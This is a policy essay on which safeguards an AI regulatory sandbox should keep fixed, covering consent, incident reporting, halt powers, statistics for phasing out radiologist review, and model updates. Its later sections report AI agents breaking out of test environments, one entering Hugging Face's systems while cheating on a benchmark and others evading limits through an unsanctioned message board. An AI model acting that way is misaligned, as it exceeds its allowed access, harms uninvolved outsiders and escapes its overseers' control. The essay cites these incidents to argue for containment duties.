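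But companies can lobby legislatures too. In 2005, after pressure from natural gas producers, Congress exempted hydraulic fracturing from part of the Safe Drinking Water Act. Written exceptions can also last long after the assumptions behind them have proved wrong. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from certain water pollution rules because, as one of its officials later explained, it did not think the area was important. Ships then discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, which led to an invasion of zebra mussels that causes millions of dollars in damage every year.

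Supporters of discretion argue that nobody can foresee which rule will matter. Rules are generalisations, and Coglianese and colleagues accept that exceptions are often needed to make them fair and efficient. For example, American regulators let Google operate a motion sensor at higher radio power than the rules allowed, after finding little risk of interference. The sensor lets users control devices with gestures, which could help people with impaired mobility or speech. A legislature would have been unlikely to list this exception in advance.

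A long list of fixed rules could also defeat the purpose of a sandbox. Britain's scan-reading pilot, for example, would lose its purpose if no safety rule could be waived. CIPL, a think tank within a law firm, recommends that regulators use "proportionate enforcement discretion" but publish clear criteria for entry and exit.

*Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025) defends sandboxes as a way to learn which rules need reform, but criticises the bill for allowing broad and lengthy waivers without a clear rationale. The two sides therefore do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of sandboxes.

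The argument about foresight is strong against a list that tries to name every hazard, but weaker against a list of duties to look for hazards and report them. Officials who decide case by case need foresight too, and the FAA waived the analysis that could have provided it. The argument about lobbying is weaker than it first seems, but a legislative exception at least applies to every company in the same position and is easier for outsiders to find. These points favour a short statutory list that protects the means of discovering harm and leaves officials discretion over most other rules.

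### Consent, immunity and bystanders

According to Ahern, the idea of regulatory sandboxes came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. Financial regulators adopted the controlled test but not the independent ethics board, and the cases have differed on consent ever since.

Clinical trials and the EU's real-world tests outside a sandbox normally require consent, Singapore requires only that customers acknowledge a warning, and self-driving car companies cannot ask everyone their cars might encounter. Some of these differences are practical, but the FCA had a more fundamental concern. It doubted that ordinary customers would understand what they were giving up. Even professional test pilots could not give informed consent to a danger that SpaceShipTwo's builder had not properly explained to them.

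The cases differ even more sharply on immunity. The EU's protection covers only fines, and even the SANDBOX Act would preserve consumers' existing rights to sue. In December 2018 the CFPB went further, proposing a sandbox in which companies would be immune from federal and state enforcement and from private lawsuits (Allen 2019, *Sandbox Boundaries*). Twenty-two state attorneys general objected that the agency had no power to promise this, and the CFPB later took much the same view.

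Knight and Mitchell question even the milder forms of immunity. They argue that if a company acting in good faith inside a sandbox does not deserve punishment, neither does one acting in good faith outside it. This is a fair objection to special treatment for a company that merely joins. It is weaker when a company gives officials evidence of its own mistakes, because without some protection the company would have a reason to hide them. Neither the objection nor the case for protecting disclosure justifies making an injured customer bear the loss.

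Regulators also differ in whom they protect. The FAA's permit rules protected people on the ground but not the crew. Medical rules focus on trial patients. The EU's new rules for testing AI in products such as cars protect participants more firmly than bystanders. These differences come more from each field's history than from a common principle about volunteers and bystanders.

A patient may reasonably accept a serious risk for the chance of a cure, and a test pilot may accept one as part of the job, but a pedestrian has made no such choice. This is a good reason to allow people who have accepted a risk to face more of it than bystanders. It does not justify investigating only the dangers to bystanders, especially when the same fault can threaten both groups, as SpaceShipTwo's did.

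## Which safeguards an AI sandbox should keep fixed

A legislature that wants a short list of fixed safeguards needs a way to choose them. The eight cases suggest a sorting test, which consists of four questions about any rule that a company wants relaxed:

1. Does the rule help somebody discover a risk, like the requirement for a hazard analysis of SpaceShipTwo?
2. Does it protect people who never agreed to the test, such as the pedestrian in Tempe?
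3. Does it preserve somebody's power to stop the test?
4. Does it guard against harm that nobody can undo, such as a cancer that doctors find too late?

If all four answers are no, officials can have the power to relax the rule. If any answer is yes, the rule should be fixed, unless it only prescribes a means and somebody can check that a different means achieves the same end.

Without that last condition, nearly every safety rule would count as fixed under the fourth question. Responsible AI UK (2026) ran into this problem in its response to the AI Growth Lab proposal. It wants safety standards kept intact wherever irreversible harm is possible, but also suggests experimenting with rules that require a person to do a job. Britain's rule that a human must evaluate each scan fits both descriptions. Under the sorting test, this rule is flexible because a hospital can count the system's serious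 mistakes and compare them with its radiologists'.

Rules that reveal risk almost never qualify for this exception, since officials need the information they produce to check any substitute.

The table lists a verdict on each safeguard. The law should spell out any exceptions, so that officials can apply them but not widen them.

| Safeguard | Verdict | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Fixed | Its length and format |
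| Incident reporting and honest disclosure | Fixed | How often the company reports minor faults |
| Power to stop | Fixed | Nothing |
| Limits on scale and time | Fixed | The size of the limit |
| Redress and insurance | Fixed, with an exception | A public guarantee may replace insurance |
| Consent or notice | Fixed, with an exception | People the company cannot ask, and minimal-risk studies of existing data |
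| Anti-discrimination law | Fixed, with an exception | No fines for unintended disparities that the company finds, reports and corrects |
| Data protection | Fixed, with an exception | Reuse of existing data in an isolated environment |
| Human sign-off | Flexible | Officials withdraw it in stages, as evidence accumulates |
| Licensing | Flexible | Customers must keep any protection that depends on a licence |
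| Paperwork | Flexible | The company must keep the records an investigator would need |

### Finding and stopping harm

Before a test starts, the company should have to write down how its system could fail, whom a failure could hurt and what it will do about those risks. Even an incomplete analysis can catch dangers that somebody at the company already knows about, as with SpaceShipTwo. But AI systems often fail in ways nobody imagined, so a start-up could spend three months on a document that misses the real danger. That is a reason to limit the test and to update the analysis as results come in.

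At least one large developer accepts the principle for its own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs. It concedes that making these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard. A rich company can afford this work more easily than its smaller rivals, so officials should still require documentation from a firm whose software only summarises notes, but accept a few pages.

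Strict reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for faults. To prevent this, the law can protect a company from fines for faults it reports promptly, while still punishing concealment and preserving victims' claims. Companies should report severe harm to the regulator within 24 hours of learning of it, as in Utah's newer medical pilots. They should also provide the original data, because a company's own account can omit a great deal, as Cruise's written reports did.

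Britain has no such duty for AI in general. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including no mandatory incident reporting and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. A sandbox could fill both gaps for the products inside it, even if Parliament took years to fill them for other products.

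Companies have good reason to fear a regulator that can stop a test at any moment, because an official who overreacts to a news story could ruin a start-up with two months of money left. Suspension should therefore be easy to impose but quick to challenge, with written reasons within a few days and a prompt appeal. The test should stay suspended during the appeal. Responsible AI UK cites OECD advice that the terms of a test can set thresholds in advance, such as a number of complaints, for pausing or ending it. Thresholds make a stop more predictable, but officials still need a general power to stop tests because thresholds can't be written for failures nobody foresaw.

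Politicians are starting to want the power to halt AI systems outside sandboxes too. In November 2026, California's governor promoted a "kill switch" to halt dangerous AI releases, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It would be strange if officials had less power over a sandbox experiment than over a finished product.

### Rights of the people affected

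The right to compensation should be fixed because it protects everyone the test might hurt, including people who never agreed to it. Compulsory insurance is harder to defend. An insurer may refuse to cover a new product, or charge a premium that only a large company can pay, and the sandbox would then exclude the start-ups it was meant to help. But if no insurer will take the risk, dropping the requirement means the patients bear it. A government that thinks the test is worthwhile can instead guarantee the compensation itself.

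Someone also has to decide in advance which company pays compensation. A hospital might buy a scan reader from a start-up that built it on a large developer's model. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, says powerful developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The Royal Statistical Society's submission on the Growth Lab (RSS, 2026) calls for responsibility for costs and failures to be settled before a live test. Which? adds that redress works differently in different sectors, so a claim that spans several could become very complicated. A patient should therefore be able to claim from one named organisation, which can recover the money from the others later.

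Companies should have to ask for consent when a test could affect someone's treatment, money or rights, and at least give notice when they cannot ask. The FCA had good reasons to doubt how well consent protects ordinary customers, but a short notice is useful even without consent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights points out that people often do not know AI is affecting them. A patient who does not know that software read their scan is unlikely to report the software's mistakes.

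The exception should cover bystanders, emergency patients and low-risk studies of old records. In return, the company should provide substitutes for consent like those used in emergency trials, and bystanders should face no more danger than they usually do.

Which? asked the government to add protections against discrimination to the Growth Lab's red lines. If it does, companies may avoid looking for disparities, but the narrow protection from fines in the table solves most of this problem without suspending the law. Officials would also learn little from suspending it, because a test with 1,000 participants might include only 40 people from a particular minority, too few to show that the protection was unnecessary.

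Data protection law combines principles and procedures, so making all of it non-waivable could block useful tests over paperwork. Responsible AI UK would allow some procedures to be simplified but keep principles such as fairness, transparency and purpose limitation, which restricts the use of data for new purposes. It also argues, rightly, that a leak of medical records or biometric identifiers is an irreversible harm, since people can't change their faces the way they can change a leaked password.

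An exception for reusing old data goes further than the network proposes, because it relaxes purpose limitation. The exception is still justified if the company meets conditions like those in Article 59 of the EU's AI Act. Without it, a hospital could not reuse old X-rays and would have to test its software on new patients instead.

Relaxing these rules more broadly could also hurt companies that never entered the sandbox. Eleonor Duhs, the data protection lawyer, told IAPP that departing from international standards could damage Britain's trading relationship with the EU, which depends partly on data protection.

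### Licences, paperwork and human sign-off

Licensing can be flexible in a sandbox, provided that customers keep the protections that normally come with a licence and an official actually approves the test. The serious argument for keeping the requirement is that a licence is often the only point at which an official checks a company before it can hurt anyone. But officials can do the same check when they admit the company to the sandbox, and can look more closely at the particular product.

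Officials should be free to drop duplicate forms, accept a different format or merge four applications into one. The company should still have to keep what RSS calls full audit logs, which record changes to the system, who had access to it and how it performed. Investigators may need these logs, and in Utah's prescription pilot, for example, an injured patient may need them as evidence.

Human sign-off is the hardest of the flexible rules to waive, because a person who checks each result can catch mistakes that nobody predicted. Some trials still need to remove that person, and they may do so if the company names somebody to answer for the results. Responsible AI UK's condition for such an experiment is that the AI can match or exceed human performance, so officials need a way to tell when a company has shown this.

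Data protection law may still require human involvement in some decisions. Duhs told IAPP that British law requires it for significant decisions about a person. Even if Parliament exempts a trial, a patient should be able to ask a radiologist to review the scan afterwards.

### When can the radiologist stop checking?

Suppose a hospital wants AI to report scans on its own, and one in 1,000 of its radiologists' reports contains an error serious enough to change a patient's treatment. The people running the sandbox have to decide how many correct reports the AI must produce before radiologists stop checking them.

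Drug safety researchers use a method called the rule of three. If a treatment causes no harm of a certain kind in *n* patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of that harm is below about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to an AI system's errors, because a system with an error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* cases without an error. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a system with a higher error rate would probably have made a mistake by then.

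| Scans with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors to expect at that rate in the next 2,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 24 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

After 250 perfect reports, which is the number of prescriptions Utah requires doctors to review in each group of medicines, the system could still be making a serious error in one scan in 83. That is over ten times the radiologists' rate. The hospital needs 3,000 perfect reports to show that the system is probably at least as good as they are. It could withdraw its checks in stages:

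| Stage | Who checks | When the hospital can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Researchers compare the results with confirmed diagnoses, and no patient's care depends on them | No serious error in 3,000 old scans |
| Double review | Two radiologists read each scan before the report goes out | No serious error in 250 new scans |
| Single review | One radiologist reads each scan before the report goes out | No serious error in 3,000 new scans, including the first 250 |
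| Delayed review | The report goes out immediately, and a radiologist reads the scan within a day | No serious error in 2,000 more scans |
| Sampling | A radiologist rereads one scan in twenty | The checks continue for as long as the hospital uses the system |

At 500 scans a month, moving from double review to sampling would take ten months. Delayed review is useful because it tests the system without prior checks but still lets the hospital call a patient back the next day. Sampling protects patients much less. It finds, on average, one in twenty of the system's serious errors, so the hospital also needs to hear from surgeons and family doctors who discover that a report was wrong.

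A single serious error should not automatically end the trial, since radiologists make them too. With one error, the highest plausible rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need 4,700 scans instead of 3,000 to reach 0.1%. The hospital should agree to this extension in advance. Otherwise, a team that has reached scan 2,900 will be tempted to decide that the error was not serious.

When some harm is inevitable, using a comparison group is better than waiting for a trial with no harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, planned to include 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in this population even without the drug, so they also followed a similar number of patients who did not take it. The hospital can do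 something similar by having radiologists report the same scans independently.

### What a perfect run can hide

Finding no errors means little if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. Radiologists should read the scan before seeing the AI's report, because they may simply agree with it if they see it first. The length of follow-up matters because some missed tumours will become apparent only a year later, when the patient has symptoms.

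The total can also hide poor performance on the scans that matter most. If 60 of the 3,000 scans show a cancer and the system finds all 60, it could still be missing up to 5% of cancers, because only those 60 scans test whether it misses them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can also use the rule of three for subgroups such as age groups. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients are children and the system makes no errors on their scans, its error rate for children could still be as high as 2%. The hospital could let the system report adults' scans without a radiologist and keep a radiologist for children's scans.

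These numbers are also the best objection to a tight limit on scale. If the sandbox caps the trial at 2,000 patients, even a perfect result would be consistent with an error rate as high as 0.15%. The trial would then expose patients to risk without being able to show that the system is as good as the radiologists.

The solution is to cap the number of scans that nobody checks in advance and allow many more checked ones. Suppose officials will tolerate at most two serious errors in unchecked reports, using the most pessimistic plausible error rate. After 250 perfect scans, that rate is 1.2%, so they could allow 167 unchecked scans. After 3,000 perfect scans, they could allow 2,000. The law would always require a cap, but officials would set its size based on the evidence.

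No sandbox is large enough to rule out very rare failures. The hospital would need 300,000 scans without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 scans, and doing that many would take it 50 years. A successful trial is therefore a reason to allow wider use while continuing to monitor the system and count its failures.

### Models that change during the test

The calculation works only if the hospital tests the same system throughout. DSIT complains that some existing rules are written for products that stay the same, and AI developers have good reasons to improve a model during a trial. But if the scan reader's developer replaced the model every month, no version would read more than 500 scans, and the highest plausible error rate would never fall below 0.6%. If it released a major version every eight months, as Upstart did with its lending model, each version could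 read 4,000 scans.

An AI sandbox should impose a fixed duty on companies to control updates. The company should tell the regulator what it is changing, test the new version before it affects anyone, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. After a major update, the scan reader could repeat the archive test in a few hours, using scans the developer has never seen and so cannot have used for training. It would then return to single review for at least 250 new scans. This is a compromise, because 250 scans can reveal only gross failures and the archived scans may not resemble the new ones.

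A developer that discovers a dangerous fault should be able to immediately switch off the faulty feature or restore an earlier approved version, and inform the regulator afterwards. That makes the system safer without letting untested code reach patients.

Even an unchanged model can perform worse if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. Statisticians call this data drift, and RSS wants companies to plan for it before they enter the Lab. The hospital should treat a new scanner much like a new version of the model.

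### One fault, many users

A radiologist who tends to overlook a certain kind of fracture puts only their own patients at risk, and a colleague may notice. If a hundred hospitals use an AI system with the same weakness, they will all miss the fracture, perhaps on the same morning. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that because of the scale and speed of AI use, harm may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly".

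This makes limits on scale more valuable for AI than for most products. A company should release a new version to one hospital first and wait for results before sending it to the rest. Officials should also add up the exposure across tests, since five companies with separate agreements may all have built their products on the same model, and a fault in that model would affect all five tests.

Repeated faults also weaken the evidence. The rule of three assumes future scans will resemble those in the trial, but 3,000 scans from one hospital's machines provide little evidence about how the system will handle another manufacturer's images. A trial at three hospitals with different equipment would give better evidence from the same number of scans.

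### Systems that leave the test

Most sandbox rules assume that a product will stay where its developer puts it, but in July 2026 an AI agent, a system that can take actions on a computer by itself, broke out of a test environment. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent, which ran on OpenAI's models, was working on a cybersecurity benchmark when it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had cheated on its task rather than gone rogue.

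If Woodward is right, an agent that is neither strange nor malicious could fail this way when breaking the rules is an effective way to reach an ordinary goal. Keeping a system inside its test environment protects outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test, so this safeguard should be fixed.

In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the House of Commons science committee says that several agents got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The chair asks what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to other incidents that year in which agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

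Running every test on isolated computers is an obvious precaution. RSS suggests that the Growth Lab manage a secure environment and let companies move models or data out only with explicit approval. This would help, but the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools and has restricted their internet access.

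A containment duty should therefore require the company to give the system only the access it needs, watch what it does with that access, and be able to cut it off quickly. If the system affected an outsider anyway, the company would have to tell both the outsider and the regulator.

The duty to contain an AI system is easy to meet for software that turns an X-ray into a paragraph of text, because software with no internet access and no ability to run other programs has few ways to get out. An agent that books appointments, sends emails and changes patients' records needs much closer supervision. The law can fix the duty to contain the system and let officials decide which measures are enough for each product.

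### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot get them back. A regulator could end the trial the next day, but people around the world could still use the model and remove its safeguards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in Britain's framework.

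A company should not be allowed to publish the weights of a model it is testing until the test has ended and the regulator has assessed the results. Officials should not be able to waive this ban, because publication would make the power to stop the test ineffective and any harm from the model much harder to reverse.

Supporters of open models reply, with good reason, that publishing the weights lets independent researchers look for faults the company missed, and lets a hospital run the model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. During a trial, however, the company can provide most of these benefits by giving copies to the hospital and selected researchers under contract. The recipients would also need to keep their copies secure, because some risk of a leak would remain.

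The ban should cover only weights that the company has not already published. Many products use open models that anyone can download, and a sandbox cannot undo their release. If a start-up adapts one of these models to read scans, the regulator can still stop it from publishing the adapted version during the trial.
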